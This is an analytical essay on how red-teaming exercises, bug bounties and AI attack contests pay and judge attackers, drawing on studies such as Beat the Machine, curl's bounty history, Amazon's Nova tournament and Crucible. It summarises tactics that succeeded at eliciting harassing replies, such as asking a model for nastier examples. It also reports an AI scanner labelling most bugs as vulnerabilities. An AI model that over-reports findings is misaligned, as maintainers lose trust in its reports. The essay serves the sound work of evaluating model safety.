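In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find classifiers' mistakes. One classifier estimated how likely a web page was to contain hate speech, so that advertisers could avoid such pages. MTurk workers submitted addresses of pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what the pages contained.

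In the first version, workers had to wait from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately and gave them provisional bonus points, which became money once the judges had confirmed the mistake.

This caused new problems. The organisers mainly wanted pages with hate speech that the classifier had missed, but workers found it much easier to submit harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and always saying the classifier was wrong.

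Workers made false claims even though the bonus depended on an independent check, probably because they had so little to lose. The base fee was a fifth of a cent per page. If the judges wrongly accepted just 2% of false claims, and each paid the full 50 cents, submitting a random page would earn a cent on average, five times the base fee. The check kept most false claims out of the data, but it didn't stop workers from making them, and the judges still had to read the pages.

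Attenberg and colleagues responded by splitting the task in two, so that workers looked either for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless or for harmless pages that it had labeled offensive. If someone looking for missed hate speech submitted a page that the classifier had clearly flagged, the system could reject it before a judge saw it. The researchers also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents for complete confidence.

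Under the final design, 27% of the pages that workers submitted to the hate-speech classifier exposed a mistake, compared with 9% of pages that the researchers sampled from its output in the usual way. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figure was more than 25%, compared with 16%. In about a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence. Ordinary sampling tends to miss such mistakes because it finds most errors where a classifier's confidence is low.

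The experiment compared paid searchers with a sample of pages, not with searchers on a flat wage, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. It does show a way around the multitask problem. The organisers wanted surprising failures as well as a large number of them, and they had a measure of surprise that workers couldn't inflate through their own claims. Chatbots don't usually provide a comparable measure of how serious or unexpected a harmful reply is.

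### Bonuses that wait for a second opinion

Several projects that collected examples to fool language models, including the photograph questions and Adversarial NLI, also made the bonus depend on a check. A later project is more informative about the bonus's effect because it included workers who had no model to fool.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues asked MTurk workers to write statements that either followed from a short passage or didn't. Some workers saw a model's answer to each statement and earned a bonus whenever a statement fooled the model and later passed a check. One group of these workers faced the same model throughout, while another faced a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds. A third group just wrote statements.

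At least three other workers, who were not allowed to write statements, then labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If all three agreed, the researchers kept it. Otherwise two more workers labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. They also removed statements that more than one worker had flagged as malformed.

| Group | Statements written | Statements kept | Share discarded |
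|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 30% |
| Unchanging model | 11,000 | 7,102 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 11,000 | 6,911 | 37% |

Writers who had no model to fool still had 30% of their statements discarded, so the bonus can't explain most of the discards. Trying to fool a model raised the rate by only five to seven percentage points, to as much as 37%. Even that increase may not reflect carelessness or exaggeration, because statements that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

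The comparison is limited because statements were discarded when the checkers disagreed with each other or flagged them as malformed, which is different from a false claim that a model had failed. Writers also received the bonus only if their statements passed the check, so they had little reason to submit ambiguous ones. The gap might have been wider if the researchers had paid for every apparent success.

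### Paying red-teamers for novelty

The most direct evidence on red-teamers' pay comes from two experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter, the economists who described the four roles in a red-teaming exercise. They published an unfinished draft in 2025 and a fuller account as a chapter of Walter's 2026 dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*. They tested whether a bonus could stop red-teamers from all finding the same failures.

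The participants were 521 people recruited in April 2025 and 554 recruited in July through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person held three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with fairly weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. An automatic moderation tool from OpenAI scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1, and participants saw the score immediately.

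A second program measured each reply's novelty. It converted the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far it was from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained in another conversation. A reply much like an earlier one scored close to 0, and a completely different one scored close to 1.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of two payment schemes. In both, the best reply in each conversation determined the bonus. For one group, the bonus was a fixed sum multiplied by the harassment score. For the other, it was the same sum multiplied by both scores:

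bonus = fixed sum × harassment × novelty

Multiplying by a number below 1 reduces the bonus, so the second group could expect to earn less in April. If it did worse, lower pay might have been the reason. In July the researchers therefore added 1 to the novelty score when calculating the bonus, so that this group earned at least as much as the other for the same level of harassment.

The researchers judged success by novelty-weighted harassment, which is the harassment score multiplied by the original novelty score. They expected the novelty bonus to raise it, but it fell in both experiments:

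| Average score | April: harassment bonus | April: novelty bonus | July: harassment bonus | July: novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus reduced harassment by more than a fifth in both experiments and hardly changed novelty. The evidence is stronger for harassment (p = 0.005 and 0.016) than for novelty-weighted harassment (p = 0.050 and 0.074), for which either experiment alone would be weak evidence, although the two agree. Lower pay probably didn't cause the fall in harassment, because harassment also fell in July, when the novelty group could earn more and sent about as many messages as the other group.

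Participants responded to the novelty bonus. Their messages covered a slightly wider range of meanings than those of participants offered the simple bonus, and centred on somewhat different topics. They also used hate speech less often. In April it appeared in 37% of their conversations, compared with 46% in the other group, and in July in 38%, compared with 48%. But the model's replies were no more varied. Walter thinks participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. In April, for example, conversations in which people asked the model to play a role averaged a harassment score of 0.52 with the simple bonus and 0.44 with the novelty bonus.

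In *Beat the Machine*, the organisers adjusted the bonus to reward the more valuable failures, and workers found many of them, but a similar adjustment here made the attackers worse at the main task. One difference may be that participants could tell from a low novelty score that they were in familiar territory, but not where else to look.

Among replies that scored at least 0.1 for harassment, those from the novelty group were more novel on average in both experiments. Walter therefore recommends that organisers reward novelty only in replies that reach a minimum level of harm. This is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it, because the researchers applied the minimum afterwards, which removed the many failed attempts that the novelty bonus had encouraged. Participants who knew about a minimum from the start might have behaved differently.

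The draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), found one advantage for the novelty bonus. In the April experiment, it bought more novelty-weighted harassment per euro. The dissertation rightly attributes this to the payment formula. In April, the novelty group's bonus was its novelty-weighted harassment multiplied by a fixed sum, so the amount per euro of bonus was the same whatever participants did. The other group was paid in full for harassment even when it was not novel, so it was bound to look more expensive. In July, when the formula favoured the novelty group, the advantage disappeared.

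Skill seems to have mattered more than either bonus. The top-earning half of participants produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment, though this is partly by definition, since their earnings depended on the same scores. Many participants also chose weak tactics. Hate speech, insults and the promotion of violence were the most common approaches, but in April their average harassment scores were only about 0.19 to 0.35. Asking the model for more examples, or nastier ones, was less common and reached 0.55 or more. People won't learn which tactics work from a larger bonus, so Walter recommends choosing skilled red-teamers and teaching them what works.

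A program graded every reply, so no participant could earn money by over-claiming. The experiments therefore provide evidence only about how pay affects the way people attack, not how they grade. They also can't show whether a bonus is better than a flat fee, because everyone earned a bonus for harassment.

Participants can still earn money without finding a real failure when the grader is automatic. They were paid for replies that the moderation tool scored highly, whether or not a person would have considered them harassing. They could, for example, write an insult and ask the model to repeat it, but few seem to have tried this. In April, phrases such as "repeat after me" and "say exactly" appeared in less than 1% of conversations in either group, although searching for set phrases would miss requests worded differently.

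## How do bug bounties and prize competitions decide what to pay for?

In a bug bounty, a software company invites independent researchers to look for security flaws in its products and pays those who report one. The researchers seldom get to decide whether the flaws they report are real, so they don't have the conflict of interest that red-teamers have when they grade their own attacks. But the decision usually falls to the company, which has to pay if it accepts the claim.

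### From a report to a payment

Suppose a researcher finds that she can open another customer's invoice by changing one digit in a web address. She checks the company's scope, a published list of the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. She then submits a report with the steps and a proposed severity rating through a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many organisations. A reviewer repeats the steps to see whether the invoice appears, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and decides how serious it is. The company pays according to the reviewer's rating, even if the researcher proposed a different one.

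Her claim can fail at any of these points. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, sorted the reasons why reviewers on HackerOne reject reports of leaked information, the most common type of report. These are some of them:

| Reason for rejection | Was the researcher wrong about the software? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can't reproduce the problem | Probably |
| The affected system is outside the scope | No |
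| The problem is real but too minor to act on | No |
| The developers intended this behaviour | Not necessarily |
| Somebody has already reported the problem | No |

Reviewers sometimes reject accurate reports. One researcher showed that a website was revealing the full path of a file on its server, but the reviewer marked the report as needing no action because the site was out of scope.

Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which organisations had not accepted 1,400 (14%). The rejection rate for all submissions may well be higher, because the collection excludes private reports and neither side has much reason to publicise a rejected one.

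### Why researchers submit reports they haven't checked

A bad report takes up the reviewer's time. The researcher could often have avoided it by testing her suspicion more carefully, but her incentives can differ from the company's. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled this problem in a 2016 paper, *Banishing misaligned incentives for validating reports in bug-bounty platforms*.

Suppose the bounty is £500 and the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that she has found a real flaw. Writing up and submitting a report takes £5 worth of her time. Testing the suspicion properly takes £40 worth, but it would settle the matter. If she submits at once, she makes an average of

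0.2 × £500 − £5 = £95

and if she tests first and submits only a real flaw, she makes

0.2 × (£500 − £5) − £40 = £59

She is £36 better off if she skips the test. More generally, if p is the chance that the flaw is real, s the cost of submitting a report and c the cost of testing, it pays to test first only if

(1 − p)s > c

The size of the bounty does not affect a researcher's incentive to test a suspected flaw before reporting it. She collects the same bounty for a real flaw whether or not she tested it, so testing only saves her the effort of submitting reports that will fail. A company that doubles its bounty will attract more researchers but give them no new reason to check their work.

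If reviewing a report costs the company £100, it wastes £400 on average for every five untested suspicions submitted, because four turn out to be wrong. The researcher could have tested all five for £200. Charging her more than £45 for each rejected report would make testing worthwhile for her. The charge could be lost standing instead of money, since HackerOne shows each researcher's reputation and other long-term measures of performance on a public profile. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real flaw.

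Organisers of a contest can build such a charge into the score. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for automated systems that find and repair flaws in software. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, a system's score on each challenge depended partly on the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the reduction was negligible, at 50% it was 6%, and at 40% it was 13%. These figures fit the formula

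multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of accurate submissions. The formula tolerates a fair amount of guessing. Suppose each accurate submission is worth one point, and a system makes ten accurate submissions and ten wrong ones. It scores about 9.4. If it became more cautious and withheld all ten wrong submissions but also one accurate one, it would score 9. With forty wrong submissions instead of ten, though, its score would fall to 5.9. The organisers wanted to leave room for experiment without rewarding systems that submit everything.

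### How curl lost patience with its bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small group of volunteers and paid developers maintains it. During 2025 it received a growing number of reports that people had written with AI. Zheng and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which reports look convincing at first but contain invented evidence, and maintainers spend hours disproving them. In terms of the calculation above, language models had made it much cheaper to submit a report, while checking one still took work.

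According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies for false reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but anyone could open a new account the next day. He also shamed people in public, which helped somewhat. None of this changed what a reporter could gain from a false claim. LWN's account includes the remark that "every report is labeled critical", as one would expect when more serious flaws earn more money and an exaggerated rating carries no penalty.

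Stenberg closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. Curl left HackerOne, tried handling reports on GitHub, and returned to HackerOne in March without offering any money. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was now receiving more and better reports than before.

The curl case can't show how much ending the bounty contributed to the improvement in reports. When someone asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg answered on social media, as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". If he is right, AI tools had become better at finding real flaws at about the time the bounty ended. They may also have made reports easier to check, just as earlier tools had made them easier to write.

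Curl's experience does show that people will report flaws in large numbers without a bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that curl was receiving about ten new reports a day in late October. Some reporters may want to improve software they use, and others may want the credit, since curl names its contributors when it announces a vulnerability.

By then the reports were typically accurate, though much too long, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*, which argues that curl can't ignore real vulnerabilities just because AI found them. The maintainers' problem was now the time it took to read accurate reports and fix what they described.

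Curl no longer had a bounty to cut, so it made its reporting process more open instead. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Reports of high and critical flaws remain private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in the past few years quickly turned out to be below high severity.

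### Forty-five vulnerabilities, or five

In November 2026, curl's maintainers had an unusual chance to check a large batch of claims from a single source. They had asked Anthropic to include curl in a service that scans free software for security flaws. On 5 November the service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts on the 45:

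| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong claim had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers also lowered the only medium rating to low.

Only 11% of the claims were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but 91% described a real problem. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Under the formula that fits the AI Cyber Challenge, a batch with 11% accuracy would lose about 62% of its score, while one with 91% accuracy would lose almost nothing. Before applying the formula, someone has to decide whether a report of a real problem that isn't a vulnerability counts as accurate.

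This was over-claiming by curl's standard, and it happened without a bonus. Anthropic may have a commercial interest in showing that its scanner finds a lot, but we can't tell from these figures whether that affected the labels. A scanner could also label too many bugs as vulnerabilities because its developers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real vulnerability.

Curl had also decided to raise its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so that more unlikely problems would count as ordinary bugs. Nearly all of Anthropic's claims were on the boundary between the two. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received described ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. The gap probably arose partly because the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities too readily and partly because the maintainers had become stricter. Nobody has regraded the older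 reports by the new rule to separate the two effects.

Curl's maintainers also have competing interests, although they pay nothing. If they confirm a vulnerability, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires them to write a public advisory, work out which versions are affected and request an official identification number. An ordinary bug only needs fixing, so overworked maintainers have a reason to prefer "just a bug". But some of them sell support for curl to customers who expect a secure product, so overlooking a serious flaw could lose them business. It is hard to say which interest is stronger.

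### When the judge pays the bill

A company that runs a bounty has a more obvious reason to be strict. Suppose it pays £2,000 for a high-severity flaw and £500 for a medium-severity one. The company saves £1,500 if its reviewer rates the invoice flaw as medium, and the full £2,000 if he calls it out of scope. It can still fix the flaw, because the researcher had to explain it before anyone could judge it and can't take the information back if she dislikes the verdict.

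The most convenient reasons for rejecting a report are matters of judgment. A reviewer who says he can't reproduce the problem risks embarrassment if someone else can. He is much harder to prove wrong if he says the problem is minor, or that the developers accepted it as a compromise between convenience and security. The company also writes the scope, so it can exclude whole categories of flaw in advance without rejecting anyone unfairly.

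Companies have reasons to pay fairly. If they become known for rejecting good reports, skilled researchers will look for flaws elsewhere, and some may publish or sell the flaws they find. The reviewer is also usually a salaried employee who gains nothing personally from rejecting a report unless he has a budget to protect. These pressures are probably strongest when the researcher is well known and the flaw is serious, since a beginner with a minor flaw has little leverage over the company.

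Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that a researcher's reputation affects whether their report is accepted. They compared pairs of very similar reports about the same type of weakness, where reviewers had accepted only one. The accepted report tended to come from the researcher with the higher reputation. Reviewers may be using reputation as a shortcut, since someone who has often been right is more likely to be right again. The reports may also differ in ways that comparing their text doesn't reveal, such as whether the demonstration worked. But if two people report the same flaw, payment shouldn't go only to the better-known one. A red-team organiser can easily prevent this by hiding the attacker's name from the judge.

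Acceptance figures alone can't show whether a company is too strict, for the same reason that a low survival rate in red-teaming is hard to interpret. To find out, someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the rejected reports.

A researcher who disagrees with a verdict can ask the reviewer to look again or turn to the platform. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, a 2023 study, cites HackerOne's guidance on mediation between researchers and companies. A mediator generally tries to help the two sides agree but doesn't impose an agreement, so the company may still make the final decision.

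Curl's maintainers have to explain why they reject a report, and they publish every report, valid or not, once they have dealt with it. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how each public report starts with a label that invites comments. After the maintainers reach a verdict, anyone with a convincing objection can ask them to reconsider, and Stenberg hopes that outside opinions will "help the curl project stay honest". The same team decides on the objection, so there is no independent judge. Still, an outsider could read the rejected reports and count those that were wrongly rejected, which is impossible when a company keeps them private.

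### Reproducing a failure that doesn't always happen

Bounties have also spread to AI systems. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) cites one that Anthropic announced in 2025 for testing its safety defences. The same conflict of interest arises in AI bounties, but it is harder to define what counts as reproducing a failure.

If a website reveals another customer's invoice today, it will normally do so again when the reviewer repeats the steps. A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose an attack works in 20% of attempts. A reviewer who tries it three times has a 49% chance of seeing it work at least once:

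1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

In about half of all cases, then, the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the failure isn't real. If he tries ten times, his chance of reproducing the failure rises to 89%. A developer that wants to pay less could allow fewer attempts without making a dishonest judgment. Rules that require reproduction should therefore specify how many attempts the reviewer makes and how many must succeed.

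Contest organisers can avoid this difficulty by running the attacks on their own computers and judging the recorded conversation. The attacker then can't invent a reply, and the reviewer doesn't need to reproduce the model's reply. The organisers must still decide which replies count, and a tournament that Amazon ran in 2025 shows how much that decision matters.

### A tournament with two scoring rules

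*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of tournaments between university teams. Five teams built automated attackers, and five built programming assistants that tried to resist them. Each attacker held 200 conversations with each assistant, and each side could send up to five messages per conversation. Because the attackers were automated, no human attacker was hoping for a particular verdict during a conversation, though the teams still wanted to win.

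Amazon, the organiser, used two methods to decide whether an attack had succeeded. First, a static analysis tool, which checks code for known kinds of weakness without running it, examined any Python code the assistant had written. If the tool found a vulnerability of at least medium severity, the attack counted as a success. Otherwise, three cybersecurity experts from an outside firm read the conversation and decided by majority vote.

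| | Static tool | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | Those with Python code | Those in which the tool had found nothing |
| What counted as success | A vulnerability in the code | Help with a malicious request |
| Did the request have to be malicious? | No | Yes |
| Did the code have to be dangerous? | Yes | No |

For the last row, the experts judged the attacker's request because reading all the code to decide whether it was malicious would have been slow and prone to error. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code, the attack counted as a success. Detailed explanations of how to carry out a cyberattack also counted.

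The two rules reward nearly opposite tactics. An attacker can score with the tool by asking an innocent question and hoping for careless code, but to score with the experts it has to make its bad intentions clear and still get an answer.

One of the attacking teams, from NOVA University of Lisbon, published its results for each rule. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, give percentages for every type of attack in the second tournament, which work out to about these numbers of successful conversations:

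| Assistant | Accepted by the tool | Accepted by the experts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 140 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 155 |
| 3 | 85 | 10 | 105 |
| 4 | 92 | 39 | 69 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 169 |
| All | 287 | 75 | 638 |

The tool accepted 287 of the team's 362 successes, nearly four-fifths. Horal and colleagues describe the human evaluation as stricter, but the figures can't establish this, because the experts never saw those 287 conversations and applied a different test to the rest. If Amazon had used only the experts, the team's success rate could have been anywhere from 7.5%, if they had rejected all 287, to 36.2%, if they had accepted them all.

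That is a wide range for a single set of conversations. The rule also affects which assistant looks safest. According to the tool, assistant 1 failed more than twice as often as assistants 2 and 5. Yet the experts found no failures in the 140 conversations with assistant 1 that they read, the best result of the five. Someone worried about criminals asking for malware would probably choose assistant 1, while a company whose programmers paste an assistant's code into its products might prefer assistant 2 or 5.

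The balance between the rules varied between tournaments. In the first, the tool accepted 10.8% of the Lisbon team's attacks, but the team's final score was 27.83%, so the experts must have accepted most of the successful attacks. In the third, the figures were 7.8% and 12.29%. These comparisons are approximate because final scores also reflected how varied the successful attacks were. The attackers and the assistants also adapted to each other between tournaments.

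The Lisbon team's system also adapted within a tournament, using a planning program that tried different types of attack and then concentrated on those that seemed to work. Against assistant 1, it used 111 of the 200 conversations for attacks that began like ordinary programming requests. The tool accepted 28 of these, and the experts accepted none. If vulnerable code had not counted, those conversations would not have scored, and the planner might have tried something else. The scoring rule therefore influences which failures attackers look for, as well as which ones organisers count.

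Amazon tried to prevent easy points. An attacker could score only once per conversation, and similar attacks reduced its score. An assistant lost points if it became less useful, since otherwise it could have won by refusing everything. Amazon revised the experts' guidelines several times, partly in response to the teams' comments, so the teams had some influence on the standard. For the finals, Amazon added another round of human judging. In an interview published by the Czech Technical University in Prague, a member of the team that came second among the assistants said this helped make up for the limitations of the automated evaluation.

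An attacker may have good reason to grade its own attacks accurately when the grades earn no reward. The Lisbon team built automated judges to grade its attacks because its planning program needed to know which ones were working before Amazon announced any results. These grades earned no points, and a false success would only have sent the planner after a weakness that didn't exist, so the team wanted its judges to avoid false alarms. It chose a judge that found only 75% of the conversations with malicious code but was right about 88.2% of those it flagged, over one that found 98.8% but was right about only 62.5%.

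### Letting a computer check the answer

Some contests avoid arguments about what counts as a success by giving attackers a goal that a computer can verify. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organiser hides a secret, such as a password, and participants succeed if they obtain it.

Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs a website of challenges called Crucible. Depending on the challenge, participants try to make a chatbot reveal protected information, follow a forbidden instruction or misuse a connected system. Crucible confirms a success with a digitally signed token, a code that participants can't forge. Participants don't judge their own success, so wanting to have succeeded doesn't affect the result.

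In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Only 4,214 attempts (1.97%) succeeded. If human judges had reviewed every attempt and wrongly accepted 2% of the failures, they would have added about 4,200 false successes and roughly doubled the measured success rate. Checking a signed token instead should bring the error close to zero, and each check takes almost no effort.

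The ease of checking answers matters as much as the accuracy. A participant can submit a thousand wrong answers without taking up anyone's time, so Crucible doesn't need to charge for false claims. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, have to read every report to find out whether it's useful.

Even with automatic checks, the success rate depends on what is counted. In the same data, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they attempted, counting each pair of a person and a challenge once. One participant made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, and so had a large effect on the lower figure.

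The success rate also depends on which challenges the organiser sets. Attempts succeeded 28.14% of the time on the easiest challenge and 0.03% of the time on the hardest. The hardest drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, which lowered the overall rate. Dreadnode could have reported a higher rate by leaving that challenge out, without changing any verdict.

Mulla and colleagues also found that people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The token makes these counts reliable, but it doesn't explain the difference. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled or more persistent to begin with. The researchers also counted people as automated if they used a program for only part of a challenge, and some of these people may have learned a good deal by hand first.

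A computer can confirm that a chatbot revealed a particular password, but many of the failures that red-teamers look for don't involve a secret. A computer can't check in the same way whether a remark is an insult or whether £4,000 was "a sensible amount to start with". An organiser can sometimes make part of the question checkable, for instance by testing whether an assistant sent an email that it should have kept private. Somebody still has to decide which emails are private, but they can do so before any attacker has an interest in the answer.

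## Are independent judges better than the attackers themselves?

When software can't check an answer, a person must judge it, and in some ways the attacker is the best qualified. She knows what she was trying to elicit. She may have chosen the topic because she understands it, or because the harm concerns people like her. If she grades the answer herself, other people don't have to read the harmful text, and she can immediately use her verdict to decide what to try next.

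Outside judging also takes a lot of time. In *STAR*, two people judged each of the 8,360 conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. That makes 16,720 readings before any arbitration. If each took five minutes, they would take almost 1,400 hours in total, which the organiser could have spent on new attacks.

*STAR*'s judges had no stake in the outcome, yet they agreed with each other only moderately. An organiser who replaces the attacker with an outsider may therefore swap a slightly biased judge for one who doesn't understand the conversation.

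### How an outsider can reject a real failure

Suppose the invented red-teamer Ines used to work in a pharmacy and is now testing a rule against dangerous medical advice. In her second message, she tells the chatbot that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder. They talk about sleep and exercise for ten minutes, and then she asks what she could buy for her headache. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen at the dose on the packet.

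Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level, so Ines ticks "broke the rule". An outsider who doesn't know this sees ordinary headache advice and ticks "followed the rule". A second outsider would probably do the same. Their agreement would look reassuring, and a majority vote would overrule Ines's correct verdict.

This is a good argument for using what Ines knows, but a weaker one for letting her decide. She could note in one sentence that she had mentioned lithium and that ibuprofen interacts with it. The outsider could then find the message and look up the interaction in a couple of minutes.

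Her inside knowledge can also mislead her. Suppose she had planned to mention the lithium but never typed it. She might still judge the reply dangerous, although the chatbot couldn't have known about the drug. An outsider who sees only the transcript can't make that mistake.

### When the less informed judge is more accurate

Whether Ines or the outsider is the better judge depends partly on how often the model fails. Suppose Ines misses 5% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies, because she is knowledgeable but hopeful. The outsider misses 40% and wrongly flags 2%. Each of them grades 1,000 attacks on a weak model and 1,000 on a strong one:

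| | Weak model (300 violations) | Strong model (20 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that Ines counts | 355 | 117 |
| Violations that the outsider counts | 194 | 32 |
| Ines's wrong verdicts | 85 | 99 |
| The outsider's wrong verdicts | 134 | 28 |

These error rates are invented, but they show that self-grading can be more accurate for a model that fails often and much less accurate for one that rarely fails. The case for having an outside judge measure the violation rate therefore gets stronger as models improve.

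A developer who wants to fix failures might still prefer Ines's list. For the strong model, her 117 claims include 19 of the 20 real violations, while the outsider's 32 include only 12. The developer would have to filter out her 98 false claims, but the outsider's list misses eight real violations.

### Judges from the group concerned

An organiser can also look for independent judges who share the attacker's knowledge. In *STAR*, medical professionals judged attacks about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack targeted people of a particular race or gender, the organisers tried to find judges from that group.

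They didn't always manage it, which made a comparison possible. Judges from the targeted group found more violations of the hate-speech rule (50% against 40%), but for the rule against stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (For the two rules together, the paper's tables give 45% against 38% or 39%. Its text gives the outsiders' figure as 30%, which the tables don't support.)

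Outsiders were more lenient about some replies but seemed stricter about others. Judges from the group more often objected when the chatbot alluded to the group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to challenge it. They also seemed more willing to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer.

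Judges from the group read 62% of these conversations and outsiders read the other 38%, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. A higher rate also isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers reasonably argue that people have a special claim to judge insults against their own group, but this argument is about whose opinion should count and doesn't show whose judgments are more accurate.

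*STAR* also had people attack the chatbot about their own group and about other groups. Attackers from the targeted group got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for other attackers. They got it to break the specific rule they had been told to target in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers. Neither difference was statistically significant. Group membership thus had a clearer effect on judging hate speech than on eliciting it, so an organiser who wants the grades to reflect the targeted group's experience should recruit judges from that group.

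Asking outsiders to imagine how others would feel is a poor substitute for asking those people directly. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people rate the safety of AI-generated images, 79% of annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. For about a quarter of all annotators, the gap was more than half a point. They may have been right that other people are more vulnerable, but outsiders judging hate speech in *STAR* reported less harm than the people concerned, so an outsider's guess could be too high or too low.

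A competition in Singapore used attackers from the cultures being tested and a separate group of judges. The government agency IMDA invited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in chatbots, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Some of their best prompts sounded complimentary, such as asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people. A Korean reader might recognize a regional stereotype in an answer that an outsider would consider harmless. IMDA therefore recommends consulting people in each country about what counts as bias and training annotators to apply those standards.

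The annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 failures the specialists reported (60%) and 1,887 of the 3,104 reported in an online round with 308 participants (61%). These totals don't show whether the attackers claimed too much or the annotators missed too much. But the annotators accepted the specialists' claims no more often than the online participants' claims, so expertise alone didn't bring the attackers and the judges into agreement.

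### What does an arbitrator add?

When two judges in *STAR* disagreed widely, a third arbitrated. The arbitrator was instructed to give an honest opinion and promised that neither earlier judge would learn the decision, which removes one reason to avoid contradicting them.

Arbitrators usually explained their decisions. In one conversation, the chatbot had told a user that not all white women are racist. One judge objected that it shouldn't call anyone racist because of their race or gender. The arbitrator agreed with that rule but said the chatbot hadn't broken it, because the user had introduced the stereotype and the chatbot had contradicted it.

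Other explanations exposed gaps in the rules. For instance, judges disagreed about whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. An organiser who reads such explanations can rewrite the rule, but would not have known to do so from a pair of ticks alone.

Most of the evidence that arbitration works comes from the researchers reading a sample of explanations and finding them thoughtful. This is encouraging, but they had no correct answers to test whether the arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate. Arbitrators also saw the earlier arguments before deciding, so a persuasive but mistaken judge could have influenced them.

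### Disagreement without an attack

Users and outside judges disagree even when nobody is attacking the model. In 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge a sample of the same replies. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

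Users had no reward for finding bad replies, so a participant's judgments can differ sizeably from an outsider's even without that incentive. The comparison with red-teaming is rough, however, because most complaints were about replies that were off topic or made no sense, and very few were about rudeness. The researchers also suspected that some users had given misleading feedback on purpose.

The figures depend on an unusual voting rule as well. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the researchers counted it as disliked if any one of them disliked it. If the three judged independently, each would have disliked only about 41% of the replies that users disliked, because

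1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

If the crowdworkers had judged independently, a majority vote would have lowered agreement with the users' dislikes from 79% to about 36% and raised agreement with their likes from 70% to about 96%. Real crowdworkers share many opinions, so the true change would be smaller. Still, an organiser who switched to majority voting could make the same users' dislikes look much less reliable and their likes much more reliable.

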